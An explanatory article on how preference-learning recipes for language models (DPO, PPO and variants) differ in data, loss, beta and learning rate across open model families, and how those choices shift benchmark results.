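# How Preference-Learning Recipes for Language Models Vary, and How Much the Choices Change Measured Results

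## What a preference-learning recipe consists of

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers usually first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then use these comparisons to move it towards answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through some version of this stage. Many researchers still call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although plenty of current versions use no reinforcement learning and no human labels.

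A preference-learning recipe is the full set of choices in one training run: the data, the pairing and filtering of responses, the training formula and its numerical settings, the starting model, and the training procedure. Two teams may differ on all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which choice is responsible for a difference between their models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that practice "varies wildly" in data, learning algorithm and evaluation. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) had a similar complaint about training formulas alone in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, because so many variants have appeared that it is difficult to tell which feature of a method brings the improvement.

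Changing even a small part of the recipe can change the results a lot. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the model, data and training formula fixed and changed two numbers: the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and beta, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. On a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the best and worst runs ended roughly 295 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a gap of that size gives the best model about an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison with the worst. The gain from preference learning over the starting model was only 176 points. The worst settings left the model below where it had started, so two teams with identical data could disagree about whether preference learning helps at all.

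### From the starting model to a set of pairs

Preference learning usually starts from an SFT checkpoint, a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The developer chooses the examples, how many to use, and the training settings. The developer also chooses whether to have a separate SFT stage, since some methods combine it with preference learning. Beyond a certain point, adding more examples may help little. Gorbatovski and colleagues made seven checkpoints from Llama 3.1 8B, using between 1% and 100% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, and then ran preference learning on each. With 5–10% of the conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset.

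The next component is the set of prompts. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists collections that draw on Reddit posts, questions in 18 subject areas, and chats between people and AI assistants. The mix of prompts determines which skills the comparisons can cover, so a developer who cares about mathematics will probably want to include mathematics prompts.

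Each prompt then needs at least two responses. People can write them, but in most recent recipes models generate them, and the developer chooses the models and the sampling settings that control how varied the responses are. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or from its starting checkpoint. Gao and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a response from the starting checkpoint is off-policy once training has changed the model.

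A person, a model or a rule must then decide which response is better. Human annotators did this for HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 chats, and GPT-4 did it for UltraFeedback, a dataset used in much of the research on preference learning. Labels can also come from votes on public forums, or from a rule such as whether the final answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4o labelled the preference data for the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, whereas in half of the pairs for the institute's later OLMo 3, the preferred response came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the other from a much smaller model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) labels a dataset for a 1-billion-parameter model in the same way, by parameter count alone. This saves the cost of judging each pair. It assumes that the larger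 model gives the better answer, which is reasonable on average, but some labels will be wrong.

The result is a preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. Two responses make only one pair, but four scored responses allow six, so the developer has to choose which to use. One factor is the reward margin, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores from an outside reward model or rater. A wide margin means the two responses contrast clearly, while a narrow one means the distinction is subtle or possibly mistaken.

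The last step before training is filtering, in which developers remove duplicates, overlong texts or doubtful pairs and decide how to mix datasets. This step can change the data greatly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which studies traits that models pick up from data with no obvious trace of them, is an extreme case. The researchers removed duplicates from an existing collection, set length limits and cut every response to its first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 740,000 pairs. They then scored these pairs with a selection rule and trained on the top 25,000, about 3%.

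### Turning pairs into training

Most training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for a number that expresses how good response $y$ is. Then

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

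The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 for $y_c$ gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Nobody observes $r$ directly, so the classic approach is to train a reward model, $R_\psi$, to estimate it. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, and $\psi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimises

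$$\mathcal{L}_R(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c) - R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones.

The second step trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses without straying too far from where it began:

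$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is a set of prompts. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Beta ($\beta$) sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. Without the penalty, training tends to push the model toward odd text that the reward model overrates.

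Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for this objective. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the reward model. For any reward $r$, the objective has an exact solution:

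$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But solving the equation for the reward gives

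$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ yields the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

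The average is again over the pairs in the dataset, and $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for response $y$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, the model's own counterpart to the reward margin.

PPO and DPO can thus start from the same pairs but use them differently. In PPO, the pairs are used to train the reward model, and the language model then trains on its own new responses, which may be to prompts that appear in no pair. DPO trains the language model directly on the responses in the pairs, so their wording and origin affect it directly. PPO also involves more choices, such as the reward model's size and data and the extra prompts, and it takes more computation because it generates text throughout training. DPO is usually offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO is online, meaning that it generates and scores new responses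 during training. Gao and colleagues stress that the algorithm does not determine this, since DPO can also run online if something is available to compare new responses. A developer who chooses DPO must still decide whether to use a loss variant, which is a method such as IPO, SimPO, KTO or ORPO that changes DPO's formula.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that, partway through DPO training, the natural log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The trained model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, 5, multiplied by beta.

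| | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Modelled preference probability, $p$ | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Loss, $-\log p$ | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Weight on the pair, $1-p$ | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the push, $\beta(1-p)$ | 0.038 | 0.0049 |

The last two rows come from the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and strength of each update. For every pair, the update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with strength $\beta(1-p)$. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whatever the value of beta. The change in log-ratios in the example reduces the update strength by about a quarter of its starting value at beta 0.1, but by almost nothing at beta 0.01. For $p$ to reach 0.9, the log-ratios would have to be 22 apart at beta 0.1 and 220 apart at beta 0.01.

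In practice, a low beta tends to make training more aggressive, even though the raw push at beta 0.01 is nearly eight times weaker. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of a constant factor like beta, but the slower fading of the weights remains. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that a large beta keeps the model near the reference, while a small one lets it drift, sometimes too far. How far it drifts also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so it makes little sense to tune beta alone.

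Developers do not agree on a value for either setting. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) treats a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ as standard, but *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports runs with a beta of 0.3 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The subliminal-learning experiment used 0.08 and $10^{-4}$, though it trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher learning rate.

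For the same pair, log-ratios of −1 and −6 are also 5 apart and give exactly the same DPO loss, even though the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. Lambert points to a run on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen responses gradually fell.

### Measuring the result

The developer's last choice is how to evaluate the model. Most results in this field come from eight benchmarks. The first three use a judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses or grades a single response, and judges have biases.

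- AlpacaEval 2 has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of the share of wins if both answers had been equally long.
- Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from users of the Chatbot Arena website. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, have a judge compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.
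- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories, and a judge usually grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- IFEval tests around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, defined 25 types.
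- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems in mathematics from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and counts only exact answers. MATH-500 is a subset of 500.
- TruthfulQA, from the paper *TruthfulQA* (2021), poses 817 questions that invite common falsehoods.
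- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Except on MT-Bench, a difference of one point means one percentage point.

Several of these tests no longer separate the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the leading models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a spread within the measurement error, while the leaders on TruthfulQA were still 6.7 points apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Experiments on recipes mostly use much smaller models, so differences between recipes often have more room to show. The 13-billion-parameter models that Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts solved between 51% and 58% of GSM8K.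 Mahadik and colleagues were still using GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval in October 2026.

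## How published recipes differ

Six open model families cover most of the range of published practice. Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 set the early pattern in late 2023. Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 followed in 2024, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 in 2025. The developers all used DPO or a close variant, but they obtained their preference pairs in quite different ways.

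| Recipe | Source of the preference pairs | Loss | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Four models' responses, scored by GPT-4; the best against a random other | DPO | Nothing |
| Tülu 2 | A filtered version of the same dataset | DPO | Nothing |
| Llama 3 | Mostly recent data collected with the best models from earlier rounds | DPO, ignoring formatting tokens | Further rounds |
| Tülu 3 | Responses labelled by GPT-4o | DPO, normalised for length | Reinforcement learning |
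| SmolLM3 | A large Qwen3 model's responses against a small one's | Anchored preference optimization | Model merging |
| OLMo 3 | In half the pairs, a large Qwen 3 model's response against a much smaller model's | DPO, normalised for length | Reinforcement learning |

The six recipes are not independent. Five come from two organisations, and Nathan Lambert is an author of the Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 papers. Where the recipes agree, it is often because one team adopted another's choice.

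### The 2023 pattern

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, people did not find data and settings that worked until about autumn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one obstacle was the learning rate, which had to be surprisingly low.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the first well-known success, started from Mistral 7B, fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each from a mix of models. GPT-4 had rated every response on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team marked the response with the highest average rating as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. The random choice was meant to add variety and make the task harder for the model, though the lowest-rated response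 would have given a clearer contrast.

The learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the SFT rate, and beta was 0.1. Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32 pairs, which comes to about 6,000 updates with one pair per prompt. No person labelled any of the pairs. The team's runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

The Zephyr team tested two of their choices experimentally. They compared different numbers of epochs on MT-Bench, and they tried running DPO on the base model without SFT, which failed badly. They also removed the datasets' "in-built alignment", as Hugging Face's model card for Zephyr calls it. This raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also more likely to produce problematic text on request. MT-Bench mostly rewards helpfulness, so it could measure that improvement but not much of the increase in problematic text.

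Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, then reused Zephyr's dataset, learning rate, beta and number of epochs for Tülu 2, built on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To their surprise, the settings worked at every size. On the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 73.9% to 85.1% for the smallest model and from 86.6% to 95.1% for the largest. Scores on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models respectively, probably because the training data were mostly in English. This lowered the largest model's average over seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1. The paper reports only one DPO configuration at each size, so it shows that Zephyr's settings were good enough for chat at 70 billion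 parameters, but not that they were the best available.

The Allen Institute then used the same DPO settings for its first OLMo model. According to *OLMo* (2024), the developers chose their SFT settings through small pilot experiments but followed Tülu 2 for DPO, using a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. The same three values appear in three papers because one team chose them and two others copied them, not because three teams arrived at them independently.

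### Zephyr's two values of beta

Zephyr has two published recipes, and later work can cite it for either. The paper uses a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. Hugging Face recommends a beta of 0.01 and one epoch in the instructions published with its code, *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, and states that this gives comparable performance.

According to the instructions, Hugging Face found better settings after accounting for two problems. After the release, the company Argilla found that a few thousand of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback were wrong. The training software also had a bug in its learning-rate schedule that ended SFT too early. The comparison therefore does not show the effect of beta alone, because the data, the SFT stage and the number of epochs changed too.

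The two versions have confused people who reuse the recipe. In a forum thread about a small Gemma model, *Question: did you use beta=0.1?*, eengad described 0.1 as the default in Hugging Face's code. The person who replied gave 0.01, linked to that line of the released configuration file, and guessed that the default had since changed to 0.05. A paper that compares a new method with "the Zephyr recipe" could be using either version, and the two differ tenfold in beta and threefold in training length.

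For *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, Hugging Face held the learning rate fixed and ran DPO, IPO and KTO at ten values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.9, on two combinations of model and dataset. The grid originally went from 0.1 to 0.9, but the team added 0.01 after finding that such a small value sometimes worked well.

### Newer sources of pairs

Zephyr and Tülu 2 trained on a fixed collection of other models' responses. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta instead kept collecting preference data using its own best models from earlier rounds, and each DPO stage relied mainly on the latest batches. The responses were therefore closer to what the model in training would write, though not strictly on-policy.

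Meta also computed the loss without the special tokens that mark each response's header and end, in order to make training more stable. It hypothesized that a token present in both responses receives conflicting training signals, because DPO pushes its probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. A one-line description such as "we used DPO with a beta of 0.1" leaves out this kind of detail.

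The Allen Institute kept using model-written responses and model labels, but it replaced UltraFeedback with larger mixtures of its own. The prompts also changed. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in several open datasets by task. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback but 38% of the Tülu 3 data, where mathematics made up another 17%. The Tülu 3 developers ran their own experiments on the data mixture, so their choice was more deliberate than the early reuse of UltraFeedback.

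*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that, for OLMo 2, the institute collected responses from many models and had a judge rank them. For half of OLMo 3's pairs, the institute switched to the strong-against-weak rule described earlier, after the developers had tested it.

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes as fully open, used a similar rule. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of Hugging Face's training guide, the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model has over 50 times as many parameters. Weights & Biases reports that it also supplied some of SmolLM3's SFT data, so the same outside model contributed to both SFT and preference training.

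Hugging Face used anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that it considered more stable. The right version of APO depends on how good the chosen responses are compared with what the model can already write. BestHub's summary recommends the APO-zero version when the chosen responses are far better. That condition probably holds when a 32-billion-parameter model writes them for a 3-billion-parameter one, but it might not hold for data like Llama 3's, so the choice of loss depends partly on the source of the pairs.

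### How far the settings range

Zephyr used at most 64,000 training pairs, while the three OLMo 3 runs in the table below used between 150,000 and 260,000. Epochs range from one in Zephyr's revised version to three in the early recipes, and learning rates vary much more.

| Model | Learning rate | Beta | Log-ratios in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the first OLMo | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | Summed over tokens |
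| Llama 3 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | Summed over tokens |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7B | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 5 | Divided by length |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7B | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 5 | Divided by length |
| OLMo 3 Think, 32B | $7\times10^{-8}$ | 5 | Divided by length |

Llama 3 had the highest DPO learning rate of these models, about 140 times the lowest. It is also the only one whose DPO rate matched its SFT rate, based on the SFT rate Meta reported for its largest models. The other teams lowered the rate between SFT and DPO, by a factor of 40 for Zephyr and 4 for the first OLMo.

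Learning rates can differ widely even within one project. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 use the same loss and beta, but the learning rate for the Instruct version, which answers directly, is 12.5 times the rate for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs together and kept everything else fixed. They had seen performance improve up to a point that depended on the task, then decline with further training. The counts of 150,000, 200,000 and 260,000 pairs therefore partly reflect a decision about when to stop training, not just how much data the institute had.

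Beta appears to vary even more, from 0.01 to 5, a ratio of 500. Most of this is an illusion, because the number does different work in different losses. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. The length-normalised version, which the Allen Institute adopted for Tülu 3 after comparing it with the original, divides each response's total by its number of tokens, $|y|$. The implicit margin then becomes

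$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

If both responses have the same length, a beta of 5 in this formula is equivalent to a beta of $5/|y|$ in standard DPO. That is 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, which was Zephyr's original value, and 0.01 for 500 tokens, the revised value. For the several thousand tokens that a reasoning model may write, it is 0.001 or less. OLMo 3's beta is therefore effectively lower than Zephyr's original value for any response longer than 50 tokens, although it is nominally 50 times as high.

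No single conversion works when the chosen and rejected responses differ in length. The pair in the worked example above has log-ratios of +2 and −3. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 50, the normalised margin at a beta of 5 is $5\times(2/500 + 3/50) = 0.32$. With the lengths swapped it is 0.23, whereas standard DPO gives the same margin in both cases.

Researchers in 2026 were still using both standard DPO and the length-normalised loss, sometimes in the same paper. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses standard DPO on UltraFeedback in one experiment and the length-normalised loss with a beta of 5 on OLMo 2's data in another. Mahadik and colleagues trained on the preference data for OLMo 3's Instruct model, but used standard DPO with a shared grid of betas from 0.01 to 0.04. Using OLMo 3's beta of 5 in that experiment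 would have made the penalty for moving away from the starting model more than a hundred times as strong.

Other losses use beta on different scales. SimPO, for example, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched betas from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO. It also searched values from 0.4 to 2 for SimPO's target margin, which sets how far the chosen response should lead the rejected one. For the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoint, the search selected a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ for DPO and $10^{-7}$ for SimPO.

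The developers tested fewer of their choices than the published detail might suggest. The better-supported choices include Zephyr's number of epochs, Tülu 3's loss and data mixture, and OLMo 3's learning rates, pair counts and strong-against-weak rule. Tülu 2 and the first OLMo inherited their main DPO settings, and OLMo 3's beta stayed fixed throughout its search. Mahadik and colleagues describe such reuse as general practice. It saves a lot of computation, but it depends on good settings for one model and dataset also suiting another.

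### Preference learning beside reinforcement learning

Preference learning was the last training stage for Zephyr and Tülu 2. Tülu 3 added a stage after DPO called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists the released checkpoints in the order SFT, DPO, RLVR for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

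Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes the same three stages for OLMo 3, and Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* treats this order as typical of current pipelines. It is not universal, since the SmolLM3 team merged models after preference learning to preserve performance on long inputs.

A program can check the answer to an equation, but not whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful, so preference comparisons remain useful for training those qualities. When reinforcement learning follows preference learning, the best DPO checkpoint may be the one that improves most in the later stage, not necessarily the one that scores highest before it. Most comparisons of recipes stop after preference learning, so they cannot identify that checkpoint.

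All of these figures come from developers who chose to publish them. Djuhera and colleagues note that the preference pairs used to train most frontier models are undisclosed, often because of licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns. In late 2023, Interconnects' *RLHF progress* described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as relying more on trial and error than on clear recipes and sharing little of what they had learned. The leading closed labs may use settings well outside the published range, or much larger sets of human comparisons, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

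## Where the prompts, responses and labels come from

Developers can choose the prompts, responses and labels of a preference dataset separately, but published datasets come with all three already chosen. UltraFeedback takes its prompts from existing collections, its responses from 17 models and its labels from GPT-4. A dataset built from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites uses people's questions as prompts, people's answers as responses and labels based on readers' votes. Replacing one with the other changes all three at once, and usually the number of pairs too, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

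The sources also differ in cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from the fact that extra responses are fairly cheap to generate but human labels are expensive. A team with a fixed labelling budget can therefore generate many responses and pay people to compare only some of them. When a model does the labelling, generating and labelling are both cheap, which probably explains why most of the open recipes described above use no human labels.

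### Fourteen datasets on an older model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues made an early broad comparison of whole datasets. They ran DPO on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT checkpoint separately with each of 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they computed its labels in two ways. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores. For a later experiment, they cut the larger datasets to the size of UltraFeedback, so some datasets have a second set of scores.

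| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Average | Average with 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 56.8 | – |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect labels | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall labels | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | A model | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | – |
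| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 | – |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 | – |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website users | 34,269 | 51.5 | – |

The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, but this range overstates the effect of a typical choice of dataset. Nine of the 14 runs finished within 1.3 points of the SFT checkpoint. The two lowest averages came from runs trained on Chatbot Arena votes and mostly reflect a fall in safety scores. Without those two runs, the averages range from 56.2 to 61.0.

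The best run raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, while factuality, measured with MMLU, stayed within about a point of the starting score in every run. This difference is plausible because a comparison between two answers can teach a model to be more careful or to follow a request more closely, but is a poor way to teach new facts.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that synthetic (model-generated) data worked best. The top three runs support this, but two of them used UltraFeedback. The other three synthetic datasets averaged between 56.9 and 57.2, below the human-labelled HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. A safer conclusion is that UltraFeedback was a good dataset for this model. UltraFeedback may also have had a small advantage, because the team chose the DPO settings in pilot runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and then used them throughout.

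Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the average score by only 1.1 points, but truthfulness fell from 67.4 to 56.2, slightly below the SFT checkpoint's 56.6. The average changed little because coding and instruction following improved by 2 to 3 points. When the team cut HH-RLHF and Nectar to the same size, truthfulness fell by 5.6 points for HH-RLHF and hardly at all for Nectar, so no single rule about size fits all three datasets.

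Part of the StackExchange effect may come from longer training. With three passes over the data, 500,000 pairs produce about eight times as many updates as 60,908 pairs, and the experiment did not separate the effect of more updates from that of more distinct examples. At equal size, the gap between StackExchange and the better version of UltraFeedback was 4.3 points, which is probably the fairest estimate from this experiment of the effect of dataset choice.

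### Five datasets on eight newer models

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with fewer datasets and more models. They held the training settings constant and averaged 14 benchmarks. Their five datasets were:

- TuluDPO, the preference data for Tülu 3, with 272,898 pairs.
- ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs from several open collections. It takes its name from the ORPO loss, but the team trained on it with DPO.
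- UltraFeedback, with just over 60,000 prompts.
- HelpSteer2, with 10,681 prompts and scores from human annotators.
- Code-Preference-Pairs, with over 55,000 pairs that set a working program against a version with bugs inserted.

| Starting model | SFT | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 |
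| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 46.66 | 46.45 | 45.38 | 45.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 47.08 | 47.26 | 45.78 | 46.51 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 45.69 | 49.55 | 46.51 | 45.92 |
| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 43.69 | 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.72 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 34.05 | 35.13 | 33.66 | 32.63 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 35.68 | 36.56 | 34.99 | 35.30 |

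TuluDPO came first on all eight models, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The rest of the ranking depended on the model. The ORPO dataset was second on Llama, Qwen and Apertus, and UltraFeedback was second on the other five. On SmolLM3, ORPO came last and left the model 0.9 points below its SFT checkpoint. HelpSteer2 and the code pairs also lowered the scores of both SmolLM models. A team that tested only on Llama would have ranked ORPO above UltraFeedback, which is wrong for most of the smaller models.

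TuluDPO's lead is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The dataset is about 25 times the size of HelpSteer2, so training for the same number of epochs also involves about 25 times as many updates. It overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so the five datasets are not independent. Its developers also selected the mixture to score well on a set of development benchmarks, and eight of the 14 benchmarks here also appear in the Tülu 3 experiments. TuluDPO may still be a good choice, but the result is weak evidence that its prompts, responses or labels are better than those of the other datasets.

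Scores on individual benchmarks again changed more than the averages. On Llama, the code pairs raised the average by less than 0.1 points, but they raised HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, by 12.8 points and lowered ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 9.9. TuluDPO raised IFEval by 7.9 points and MATH from 12.1 to 22.7, while the ORPO dataset gave the highest GSM8K score.

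UltraFeedback had the highest score in the 2024 comparison but never came first in this one. According to *Tulu 3*, the best new mixture beat it by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. The developers suspected that the larger model had less to learn from UltraFeedback because weaker models had written most of its responses. If so, a dataset becomes less useful as the models trained on it improve, and rankings of datasets will soon go out of date.

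### Changing the prompts

More preference pairs tend to help if they come with new prompts. In *Tulu 3*, scores rose on several benchmarks as the developers added pairs with different prompts. They then enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then to 383,000 without adding prompts, by making more pairs from the four responses to each one. The largest version was close to the maximum of six pairs per prompt. The average score barely changed, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading test, fell slightly. Six comparisons of the same four responses contain much less information than six comparisons from different prompts.

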